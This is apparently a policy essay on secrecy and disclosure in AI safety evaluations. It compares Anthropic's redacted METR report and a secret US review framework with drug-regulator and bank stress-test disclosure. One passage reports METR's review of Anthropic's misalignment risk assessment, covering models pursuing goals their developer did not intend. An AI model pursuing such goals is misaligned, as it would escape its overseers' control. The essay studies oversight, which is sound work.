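A parliamentary committee in Britain has asked to see material withheld from the public. In October 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI safety. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, asking for the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to provide it or explain each redaction.

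On the day of the deadline, White (2026) refused the request in a letter headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying Anthropic could provide neither the full report nor the omitted material. White cited commercial sensitivity and the company's usual argument about accelerating rivals, and gave the same general reason for all the cuts. White called METR's findings serious, broadly agreed with them, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, which White called "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

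Byrne (2026) replied the same day, recognising the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but arguing that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee doing essential scrutiny. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic had not published a reply by 5 December, one day after the request.

Byrne has the better argument. White's objection concerns rival developers, but the committee consists of eleven MPs. That objection would justify refusing a confidential copy only if the committee were likely to leak or publish it, which White didn't suggest. However, White's letter doesn't mention an offer of confidentiality, so Anthropic may not yet have considered one.

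A company that gives its secrets to a parliamentary committee has some reason to be nervous, because it can't enforce the committee's promise of confidentiality in court. In 2018 a House of Commons committee obtained internal Facebook emails from the head of an American software company, Six4Three, who was visiting London. A Californian court had sealed the emails. The committee published about 250 pages of them within weeks, and parliamentary privilege protected it from a lawsuit.

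On paper, the committee has more power than Byrne's requests imply. Standing Order No. 152 of the House of Commons lets departmental select committees send for "persons, papers and records", including those of private companies. Committees usually ask first, but if a company refuses, they can issue a formal order. If the company ignores the order, the committee can report this to the House, which can find the company in contempt.

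The penalties are weak. The Commons last fined somebody in 1666 and hasn't imprisoned anyone since the nineteenth century. When the political adviser Dominic Cummings refused to appear before a committee, the House found him in contempt and formally admonished him in 2019. An order also has no force abroad. The committee could summon White, who runs Anthropic's British business, but the unredacted report may well be in California. The committee's best hope is that a public finding of contempt would embarrass Anthropic, particularly while it wants to keep working with the British government.

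### The unpublished American framework

The American government keeps both the rules and the findings of its reviews secret. The rules are in the voluntary framework that the June order called for. The framework covers the government's 30 days of early access and the choice of "trusted partners", who can use a new model before the public does.

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the AI framework was finished but declined to reveal its contents. Just because things are unclassified, the official said, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Semafor reported that the White House had shown it to a select group of technology companies, and open-source developers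 were largely left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still had no answer to which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to AISI, which depends on American companies for most of the models it tests.

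On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four government bodies for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the programme, along with similar records about a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks. The group sued all four bodies on 1 September. It argued that it needed the records quickly because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the information could be out of date by the end of an ordinary lawsuit.

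Within two weeks, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the first records, 132 pages with nearly all of them greyed out. The AI critic Gary Marcus posted images of the first twenty. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the conversation.

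On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four defendants, withheld all 60 pages of records it had found, but it had to list them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the list includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

The government cited three exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act for those seven pages, and two of them are surprising. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, but Protect Democracy understood the White House to have acknowledged in August that the framework wasn't classified. Officials may have classified some of it since, which the rules sometimes allow even after a request. Exemption 5 mainly protects internal advice and drafts, so it fits poorly with a finished policy that officials have already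 shown to companies. Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires the government to withhold. The government didn't cite Exemption 4, which protects companies' confidential information, for this document, so developers' trade secrets don't easily explain the secrecy.

### Favours and punishments

People outside the government can't tell a good review from a bad one if they don't know how it works. Suppose officials clear Larch and announce that they found no serious concerns. The summary would be the same whether they had tested it for a month with the best people in the country or tested it without a biologist because their only one had resigned.

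The public may not get even a summary. In January 2026, an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister therefore withheld the first level of disclosure, that a test took place.

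Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to help their friends. A bank that gets Larch a month early can use it to find and fix security flaws in its systems while its competitors wait. When the Commerce Department first allowed Mythos 5 back into use in June, only trusted partners could use it, and neither their names nor the criteria for choosing them became public. Just Security warns that the NSA can designate a model through a secret procedure, and that the government and the developer could then agree to keep it among trusted partners indefinitely.

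People with different politics share this worry. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supports the order's rejection of licensing, warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the reviews could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers. The progressive Center for American Progress argues that the framework is already a licensing system and "voluntary" in name only. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework.

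Officials could also use a secret review to punish a company. The administration has already clashed publicly with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. In August, a federal district judge called the government's actions against the company, including the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply-chain risk, "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, "Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules", 2026). But in September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld", November 2026). There is no public evidence that officials have used the review framework this way, but if they had slowed down one company's review, outsiders would probably not know.

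### Whether anyone checks the secret bodies

Defenders of secret review can reply that some people can still examine what is hidden from the public. Judges can read classified documents in private, inspectors general (watchdogs inside federal agencies) can audit secret programmes, and legislators can hold closed hearings. Intelligence agencies already work under this kind of oversight. American law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed, and Britain has an Intelligence and Security Committee whose members are bound by the Official Secrets Act.

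Courts have done the most so far. The judge in August ruled against the government, and the freedom of information suit at least produced the list that revealed the framework's length and date. But Anthropic could sue because it knew about its designation. A company that waits 30 days for clearance while its rival waits five may never find out about the difference, and then it wouldn't know to challenge the decision in court.

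The history of American surveillance suggests that keeping details from the public is a serious problem even when judges and legislators can see them. A secret court approved the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records for years, and the intelligence committees knew about it. In early 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was watching them. Edward Snowden leaked details of the telephone programme that June, which gave people the evidence they needed to sue. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme.

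It is harder to tell what inspectors general have done. The Commerce and Treasury Departments have them, but the two White House offices in Protect Democracy's suit do not. An audit of classified testing might itself be classified, so one could have taken place without a public report.

Congress seems to have seen little. Protect Democracy alleged in September that the administration had not shown it the framework, and TechRadar also described Congress as uninformed, though some members may have had closed briefings. A proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Legislators would then no longer depend on a company's goodwill to learn about an incident, as Byrne's committee does now. They would still need separate powers to see the results of routine tests.

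## Does publishing company data destroy its commercial value? The record of drug regulators

AI developers warn that disclosure would help their rivals. Drug makers have used the same argument for decades, and regulators have published much of the companies' data anyway. Testing a new drug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so if publishing test results destroyed their value, drug makers would have suffered badly by now. Regulators mostly publish how well a drug works and keep secret how the company makes it.

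### What the FDA publishes, and when

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Before approval, the FDA's own rules bar it from releasing the data in an application, and from revealing that the application exists unless someone has already made that public (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). One exception, already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), lets the commissioner disclose a summary of selected data when the public needs it for a specific issue, such as an open meeting of the agency's advisers. British ministers similarly refuse to say which AI models AISI has seen.

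The FDA becomes much more open once it approves a drug. If the active ingredient is new, federal law requires the agency to post its file on the decision within 30 days, including the reviews by its doctors, statisticians and chemists. These reviews describe the trials, including those that failed, and their results. The file must also summarize any critical disagreements with the company or within the review team, whereas no AI evaluator routinely publishes its internal disagreements.

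The FDA withholds manufacturing methods, quality control procedures, and production and sales figures. It also doesn't routinely publish companies' full trial reports. In 2018 it invited companies to volunteer their reports for a pilot, but it published only one drug's report before the pilot ended in 2020. According to the agency's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, safety and effectiveness data generally become open to disclosure once the agency could lawfully approve a generic copy. By then the data have lost most of their commercial value, but they are still useful because patients may go on taking the drug for decades.

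### The rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the problems and often suggests how to fix them. Until 2025, the agency published these letters only if it later approved the drug. Otherwise, the public had to rely on the company's account of the rejection.

Peter Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the FDA and could read the confidential letters, tested how reliable the companies' accounts of them were. In a 2015 BMJ study, they split 61 letters sent between 2008 and 2013 into 687 separate statements of what was wrong and looked for each statement in the company's press release. They found 93, or 14%. For 11 of the letters the company issued no press release, and another 13 releases didn't match anything in the letter.

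Companies disclosed serious problems little more often than trivial ones. Their press releases included 52 of the 341 statements about safety or effectiveness in the FDA's letters. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and companies disclosed this in 19 press releases. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and companies disclosed this in only one press release. The study is old and counts all statements equally, but companies are unlikely to have left out the deaths because they seemed too minor. It is also hard to see how a competitor could have used that information to make a better drug.

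On 10 July 2025 the FDA cited this study when it posted more than 200 letters under the slogan "radical transparency". But all the letters concerned drugs it had since approved, and the vast majority were already on its website, according to Wicks and Butler (2025) in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*. The bigger change came on 4 September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It would name the companies but remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details. The public had never had access to letters for unapproved products, according to Wicks and Butler (2025) in *Radical Transparency, Act II*.

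The agency has kept this promise unevenly. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned for changes, and the FDA stopped posting letters. It confirmed the pause in July, then posted 14 letters within days (Fierce Biotech, 2026, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*). On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) described what looked like another pause. But by 2 December the agency had posted two letters it sent in November to Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics (Hobbs, 2026, *Watchdog Wednesday*).

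The company that filed the petition wanted notice before the FDA released a letter and ten days to contest the decision, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*. It didn't ask the agency to end publication. The request is reasonable and close to the week that METR gave the four companies in its pilot to comment on a draft. Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* reports that the petition challenged the policy because it could expose proprietary information. An agency that gives no warning is more likely to publish a real secret by mistake.

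The legal objection is more serious. Dickos and Butler (2026), lawyers at an industry firm, note in *CRL Release Update* that the FDA had long held that letters about unapproved drugs were exempt from disclosure, and that it changed its position without the usual public consultation. The FDA's database, *Complete Response Letters*, cites freedom of information law and the agency's own disclosure rules as its authority, but those rules seem to forbid releasing data from an unapproved application. The FDA has asked Congress for explicit permission and, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would "clarify and expand" the commissioner's discretion. CAISI would be wise to settle its own legal authority before publishing more.

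Limited staff time may have held the FDA back from publishing the letters more than fear of helping rivals did. An agency task force recommended publication in 2010, and industry objected. But Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a commissioner who later considered the idea and dropped it, said the obstacle was "never industry objections" but the number of people needed to redact the letters. CAISI, with its $10 million budget, could easily run into the same problem. Evaluators can reduce the redaction work by leaving secrets out of their conclusions.

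### Europe's clinical reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the whole European Union, has gone further than the FDA. It lists the active substances it is evaluating, so the existence of an application isn't secret. After a decision to approve or refuse a medicine, it publishes an assessment report that explains its committee's reasoning, with commercially confidential information removed. It also publishes information about applications that companies withdraw.

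Under Policy 0070, which took effect in 2015, the agency also publishes the clinical reports that companies submit. These run to thousands of pages and cover each trial's protocol, statistical methods and results, but not individual patients' records. Readers must agree not to use the reports to support their own application to sell a drug.

The company proposes redactions and has to justify each one, but the agency decides. In the first year of publication, from October 2016, the EMA accepted only 24% of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds. About 0.01% of the 1.3 million pages it published had a commercial redaction. The 24% figure suggests that when companies have the final say, they withhold several times as much as a neutral reviewer would. It doesn't show that they acted in bad faith, since they had little to lose by asking for too much. Anthropic and OpenAI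 have kept the final say over most of their redactions.

The EMA suspended the policy in December 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam and it lost many of its staff. The suspension had nothing to do with damage to companies. The agency made an exception for Covid-19 medicines during the pandemic and restarted in September 2023 with medicines that contain a new active substance, including those it had refused and those their makers had withdrawn. It planned to add other applications from 2025, such as those for new uses of an approved medicine. Canada started publishing similar reports in 2019, while the European programme was mostly closed.

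The two agencies compare as follows:

| Information | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| That an application exists | Secret until approval, unless already public | Agency lists the active substances under evaluation |
| Reasons for approval | Published | Published |
| Reasons for refusal | Published since September 2025, with interruptions | Published |
| Trial results | In the agency's reviews, after approval | In the assessment report |
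| The company's full trial reports | Not routinely published | Published for medicines the policy covers |
| Manufacturing methods | Withheld | Withheld |

Anyone can also request documents from the EMA under the EU's access to documents law, and two companies went to court to stop the agency from granting such requests. PTC Therapeutics wanted to block the release of a clinical study report on Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. MSD Animal Health wanted to do the same for toxicology reports on Bravecto, which kills fleas and ticks on dogs. The EMA had already decided to redact some details. Its redactions to the Translarna report, for example, covered batch numbers, some laboratory methods and dates that might identify patients.

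The companies argued that the law should presume such reports to be confidential as a whole. EU courts allow a general presumption of confidentiality for some categories of document, which saves an institution from examining every page. In January 2020 the Court of Justice ruled against both companies, holding that an institution may rely on such a presumption but can always choose to examine the documents individually. A company that wants something withheld has to explain how releasing it would specifically and actually harm its commercial interests, and the risk has to be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. PTC and MSD had objected in general terms, without showing which passages would harm them or how.

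White's letter to the parliamentary committee would probably fail this test, because it gave the same general reason for every cut to METR's report. Anthropic might well pass the test for individual items. The rulings show that a court can require detailed reasons without forcing companies to reveal their secrets in public, though they don't bind evaluators who work under private contracts.

Translarna also shows why outsiders might want such a report. The EU conditionally approved the drug in 2014 on limited evidence. In 2025 the European Commission declined to renew the approval because later studies had not confirmed that the drug worked.

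### What outsiders learned from the data

The best evidence that this kind of disclosure matters comes from antidepressants. In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Erick Turner and colleagues examined 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. Companies had registered 74 trials of these drugs with the agency, involving 12,564 patients. Turner's team took the FDA's verdict on each trial from its review documents, then searched medical journals for a published report of that trial.

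The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published in a journal, 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, made the result look positive, and three were published with results that agreed with the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

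Turner's team couldn't tell whether the companies had withheld the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. When the team combined all the trials of each drug, every drug beat a placebo. The published record had exaggerated the drugs' effects, so disclosure gave doctors a more accurate picture without showing that the products were worthless.

Turner's team could identify the 23 unpublished trials because the FDA had a complete list of all 74. Outsiders can't do the same for frontier models because governments don't publish a list of their tests. A full list would let them count how many results were never published, even if it gave only the first level of disclosure, that a test took place, which seems trivial for any single model. A developer would find it hard to argue that such a list reveals how it trains its models.

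Researchers also seem to have reported trials more honestly once others could check. When Turner and colleagues repeated their analysis in 2022 for four newer antidepressants, journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. Other rules also changed in the meantime, including a 2007 law that made companies post many trial results online, so the improvement can't be attributed to FDA reviews alone.

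Governments stockpiled Tamiflu, Roche's flu drug, without having the full evidence, partly because they believed it prevented serious complications. Britain spent £424 million on it. In 2009 researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, found that this belief rested on a company-funded analysis of ten trials, of which journals had published only two in full. Roche offered the researchers data under a confidentiality agreement that would have required them to keep the agreement itself secret, and they refused. Roche handed over the full reports in 2013, after a long public campaign. The Cochrane review that followed found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

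Roche disputed the conclusion, and a 2015 analysis in The Lancet did find fewer hospital admissions. The data didn't end the argument, but critics and defenders could finally argue about the same trials, which is roughly what Cotra hopes would happen with evidence about AI risk.

### Effects on rivals and investment

There is little evidence about whether disclosure harmed drug companies. No study seems to isolate the effect on research spending of the EMA's Policy 0070 or of the FDA publishing its rejection letters. Companies kept developing drugs for Europe while the EMA published their reports, but Europe is such a large market that they might have tolerated considerable harm to stay in it.

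Investors have mostly welcomed the FDA's release of its rejection letters, which contain information that companies used to hide from them. Analysts told BioSpace that the investment community saw the release as "unanimously positive". Some companies have adapted readily. In February 2026 Disc Medicine published its rejection letter when it announced the rejection, and its chief executive said the company was proud to be part of the new standard, according to BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. Hobbs now advises companies to assume, when they write their press releases, that investors will soon read the letter.

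Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, warned of a different harm, that publishing the letters could hinder discussions between the FDA and companies, according to RAPS's *Expert*. AI developers have the same worry about candour, and it is plausible for drugs too. Reviewers who know the public will read their letter may leave out tentative advice, which is often what a company most needs. It is too early to tell whether this has happened.

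There is good evidence that drug companies learn from each other's results. Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) found that after a competitor dropped a project, companies became more than twice as likely to abandon one of their own if it was for the same disease and used the same technology. This saves rivals money on projects that probably won't work. It doesn't necessarily hurt the company that failed, and patients benefit if the money goes to better ideas. Kroetsch's *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* (2026) argues that the FDA's rejection letters are similarly useful, because they contain advice that could spare other companies a failed trial.

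Good results can help rivals more directly. In September 2024 Summit and its Chinese partner reported that their drug ivonescimab had delayed the progress of lung cancer longer than Merck's Keytruda, the world's best-selling medicine. By the following summer, Merck and Pfizer had both agreed to buy rights to drugs of the same type, with Pfizer paying $1.25 billion upfront. The trial result suggested that this type of drug was worth a lot of money, though it didn't show them how to make ivonescimab. The companies behind ivonescimab announced the result themselves, presumably because they expected to gain more from investors and doctors than they lost to imitators.

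An AI developer could make a similar complaint about a very high score. If an evaluator reported that Larch, the invented model, was the first to break into a well-defended network, rivals would learn that this was possible and might spend more on trying. But developers advertise their models' best scores at every launch, so it would be inconsistent for them to call a good result secret only when an evaluator wants to publish it.

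### Where the comparison fails

Drug companies can tolerate disclosure partly because the law protects them in other ways. A patent can stop competitors from selling the same molecule for 20 years from the date of filing, even though anyone can read the patent and learn what the molecule is. Under data exclusivity, a generic manufacturer also can't rely on the original company's trials to get its copy approved until a fixed period has passed. The period is usually five years in the United States for a drug with a new active ingredient, and has traditionally been eight in the European Union. A competitor that had read every page of the trial reports would still have to wait or pay for its own trials.

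Training methods have little protection of this kind. A developer can try to patent one, but the application would make the method public, and the developer would struggle to prove that a rival was using it inside a private data centre. Data exclusivity wouldn't help either, because no regulator has to approve a model based on its developer's data. If an evaluator published Larch's training method by mistake, the developer would probably lose its advantage for good.

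The lack of patents is a strong reason to keep training methods secret, but drug regulators also keep manufacturing methods secret, whether or not the drug is patented. The closest equivalent of a clinical trial result is Larch's score on the institute's hacking exercises, and a drug company arguably has more to lose from publication than Larch's developer does. Drug makers have complained that a competitor might use their trial data to win approval in a country without data exclusivity, whereas nobody can use Larch's score to launch a model. The lack of patents therefore doesn't matter much for test results.

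The comparison with drug regulators is least helpful for evidence that is both relevant to safety and commercially sensitive, such as how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Drug regulators have mostly avoided this problem because a drug's side effects don't depend on how quickly its maker is developing new drugs.

A drug application also concerns a fixed product. The pill that patients take is supposed to be the one the company tested, so Turner's findings were useful even for drugs that the FDA had approved twenty years earlier. AI developers change their models' safeguards and instructions after launch and replace the models within months. AI evaluators can't adopt the FDA's habit of withholding data until a generic version is possible, because by then hardly anyone would be using the model. They could adopt the 30-day deadline for posting reviews, though even a month is fairly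 long.

Finally, drug companies and regulators largely agree on what counts as proof that a drug works. American law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies. The statute (available from govinfo) also lets a company and the FDA agree on the design and size of a trial before it starts. Turner's team could sort 74 trials into successes and failures because the FDA had judged each one by a main outcome chosen in advance.

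The FDA's standard for approving drugs isn't completely settled. Under its last commissioner, the agency reduced the default number of major trials it requires from two to one, according to AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*. Summit's rejection involved a dispute about what the company had to prove about its drug. Summit said the FDA wanted a statistically significant improvement in overall survival, and pointed out that no approved treatment for those patients had shown one. Even so, both sides understood what was in dispute, and an outsider could use the survival figures to decide which side to agree with.

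Larch scored 31 out of 40, but the test has no pass mark. Two experts could agree on the score and still disagree about whether the company should release the model. Published AI evidence would therefore settle fewer arguments than published drug trials do, at least until evaluators state before a test what result would worry them.

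## Does publication discipline firms or help them pass the test? The record of bank stress tests

Bank supervisors set the pass mark for a stress test before they run it. The test estimates whether a bank would still have enough capital after a severe recession. Capital is the money that belongs to a bank's owners, including profits the bank has kept. Losses use up this money before they reach depositors, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans.

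Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, weighted so that a risky business loan counts for more than a government bond. Its capital ratio is 12%. The supervisor imagines a recession in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third, and estimates that the bank would lose $9 billion on its loans while earning $4 billion from the rest of its business. Its capital would fall to $7 billion and its ratio to 7%. If the required minimum is 4.5%, the bank passes. If the loan losses were $13 billion instead, its ratio would fall to 3%, leaving the bank $1.5 billion short of the minimum.

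The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also uses the result to set how much capital a bank must normally hold. The requirement is roughly the minimum plus the projected fall. In the example, the bank's capital ratio would fall by five percentage points, so it would need about 9.5%. A bank that can make its projected losses look smaller can therefore operate with less capital, which is usually more profitable.

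### Public results and secret examinations

American banks face two kinds of scrutiny, with opposite rules on publication. The Fed publishes stress test results for each bank, including the losses it projects for different types of loan. Supervisors also examine banks by reading internal documents and questioning managers, and they rate each bank from 1 to 5 on such things as its management and its access to cash. The examination reports and ratings are confidential supervisory information, which legally belongs to the supervisor. A bank can't publish its own rating, and the Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for examination reports.

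Embedded bank examiners work in the part of bank supervision that is kept secret. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Anthropic reasons that banks know their own risks better than outsiders do, so supervisors keep resident examiners inside the largest banks to notice dangerous risk-taking early (summarised in 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This is a good argument for giving METR access, but a poor guide to what METR should publish, because an examiner who published a personal assessment of JPMorgan would probably lose their job and might face prosecution.

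METR already publishes far more than that. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, it released a review of the company's August assessment of misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developer didn't intend. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information it had withheld. METR did this work under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review, but 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic removed nothing.

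| | Stress test | Bank examination | METR inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the findings? | Everyone | The bank and its supervisors | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Who decides what stays secret? | The supervisor, within the law | The supervisor, within the law | Anthropic, within agreed categories |
| Can the tester order a remedy? | Yes, through capital requirements | Yes, through the supervisor | No |

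Bank examiners have much more power than METR. Gyges doubted that METR could check Anthropic the way a government regulator can check a bank. Anthropic normally withholds details of its models' architecture from METR, partly because evaluators work with several companies and might leak something by accident. Bank examiners also learn the secrets of competing firms, but they don't have to accept such a gap in their access.

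Secrecy is easier to defend in banking because, when examiners find that a bank is badly run, their agency can order it to raise capital or change how it operates. Formal orders of this kind are generally public. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so if it couldn't publish either, it could do little more than give advice that the company could ignore.

### What happened when supervisors published results

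In early 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors tested the country's 19 largest bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve (2009) describes the exercise as a forward-looking "what-if" rather than a test of solvency, since all 19 already met the normal capital standards. More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists took part. According to Bernanke (2009), then the Fed's chairman, the firms could lose about $600 billion over two years if the economy did worse than expected. Ten of them needed a combined $185 billion of additional capital. They had already covered $110 billion of this and had $75 billion left to raise.

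The supervisors named the ten firms and published how much capital each lacked. By November, the ten had increased their common equity, the most reliable form of capital, by more than $77 billion. Dallas Fed (2009) reproduces the Fed's view that releasing the results had helped increase public confidence in the banking system.

The Fed was judging its own work, and the US Treasury had also helped by promising to supply capital to any firm that couldn't raise enough from investors. One of the ten, the car lender GMAC, relied on that promise. Investors could therefore expect any shortfall to be covered. Without the promise, publishing the same ten names might have caused a panic.

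A European test the following year was much less successful. The Global Treasurer's *EU Bank Stress Tests Receive Mixed Response from Industry* (2010) reported that only seven of 91 banks would fall below the required 6% ratio in the worst case, and that they needed just €3.5 billion in total. Many critics already thought the test was too easy.

Allied Irish Banks was among those that passed. Its ratio fell from 7.0% to 6.5%, half a percentage point above the minimum, according to interest.co.nz. RTÉ pointed out that this result assumed the bank would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. In November, Ireland had to ask the European Union and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue, largely because of its banks, and in December the state took control of Allied Irish. In March 2011, the Irish central bank ran a harsher test and found that Allied Irish needed another €13.3 billion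 and that Bank of Ireland, which had also passed in 2010, needed €5.2 billion.

Publishing the verdicts didn't improve the test, and may have made matters worse for anyone who believed them. But most of the banks also published how many government bonds they held, country by country, and this exposed one of the test's biggest flaws. The supervisors had assumed losses only on bonds that banks held for trading. Within weeks, two OECD economists, Adrian Blundell-Wignall and Patrick Slovik, used the published holdings to show that this left out more than four fifths of the government bonds on the banks' books, which they could not have worked out from a list of the seven banks that failed.

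This is good evidence for Cotra's view that readers need to see what a verdict is based on. It also suggests that it is risky for AISI and CAISI to publish a reassuring conclusion by itself. Suppose AISI announced that Larch, the invented model, couldn't break into a defended network, but didn't disclose that it had tested the model on only one kind of network. Hospitals that believed the announcement might spend less on their own defences.

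Studies of share prices suggest that investors learn something from stress tests. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, who studied the 2009 test for the New York Fed, found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which firms would fall short but were surprised by the size of some shortfalls. A larger shortfall than investors expected pushed the firm's share price down. This supports publishing scores as well as conclusions about AI models, because experts may already know that Larch is worse than its rivals but not by how much.

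### Four ways disclosure can do harm

The economists Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra set out the case against publishing results in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014). They concluded that disclosure was beneficial overall because it promotes financial stability, but identified four costs:

1. It can stop banks from insuring each other. Banks lend to one another when they run short of cash, and this works partly because nobody knows who will be short next. If a test identifies the weak banks, the others may refuse to lend to them. In the same way, nobody would sell you fire insurance if they knew your house was about to burn down.
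2. It can encourage managers to chase a good result at the expense of sound long-term decisions.
3. It can make creditors overreact. Each may pull out because they expect the others to, even if the news doesn't justify it.
4. It can discourage traders from doing their own research. Supervisors learn from market prices, so they may then end up knowing less.

There is some evidence for the second cost. Marcia Millon Cornett and colleagues (2020) found that banks subject to the Fed's tests raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter from which each test starts, then let them fall again. This looks like window dressing, though the extra capital does make a bank safer while it lasts. The evidence on the fourth cost is more encouraging. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner (2017) found that the Fed's disclosures moved share prices and trading volumes, particularly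 for riskier banks, and saw no sign that outsiders had stopped producing their own information.

The first drawback hardly applies to frontier models, since developers don't insure one another against bad test results. The fourth seems unlikely too, because outsiders can't do much research on a model they can't use. The second clearly matters, because a developer that knows the date and subject of a public test has a strong incentive to fix what it measures and leave other problems for later.

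The harm from disclosure also depends on what the government can do next. In *Runs versus Lemons* (2017), Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon argue that a government with enough money to rescue weak banks can risk running more revealing tests, because it can stop a panic if the news is bad. Their model fits the contrast between the United States in 2009 and Europe in 2010 fairly well. European supervisors had no common rescue fund to back the test, and several governments were struggling to borrow.

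### Publishing the test itself

For most of the tests' history, the Fed published the results and the scenario but kept secret the full details of its models, the formulas that turn a scenario into losses for each bank. Suppose that in the Fed's model, hotel loans lose 5% in a recession and restaurant loans lose 10%, although the two are equally risky. A bank that knows this can lend to hotels instead of restaurants and get a better result without becoming any safer. If every bank does the same, they will all be in trouble when hotels fail. The Fed also worried that banks would copy its models instead of building their own, so that everyone would miss the same risks.

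The banks objected that they couldn't challenge the formula that determined how much capital they had to hold, because they weren't allowed to see it. Hintze (2026) traces the recent changes to a lawsuit filed in December 2024, in which industry groups representing JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and others complained that the Fed's opaque models made the results volatile. They sued even though the Fed had announced that month that it would revise the tests. The banks had a point, since outsiders could evidently find mistakes. Earlier that year, the Fed had reduced Goldman's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% after the bank asked it to reconsider.

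The two sides then asked the court to pause the case while the Fed worked on publishing its models (PwC, *Our Take*, 2025). On 24 October 2025, the Fed invited public comment on the models, how it designs scenarios, and the draft scenarios for 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2025). Under the proposed timetable, as summarised by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October each year, allow at least 30 days for comments and settle the final version by the following 15 February. It would publish full documentation of the models by 15 May.

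In February 2026, the Fed froze banks' capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate them using models that took the comments into account. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who used to run bank supervision, dissented. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he argued that public consultation on the models would make the tests stagnate. A supervisor that must consult on every important change will make fewer of them, and Barr cited the freeze as evidence that the tests were already stagnating.

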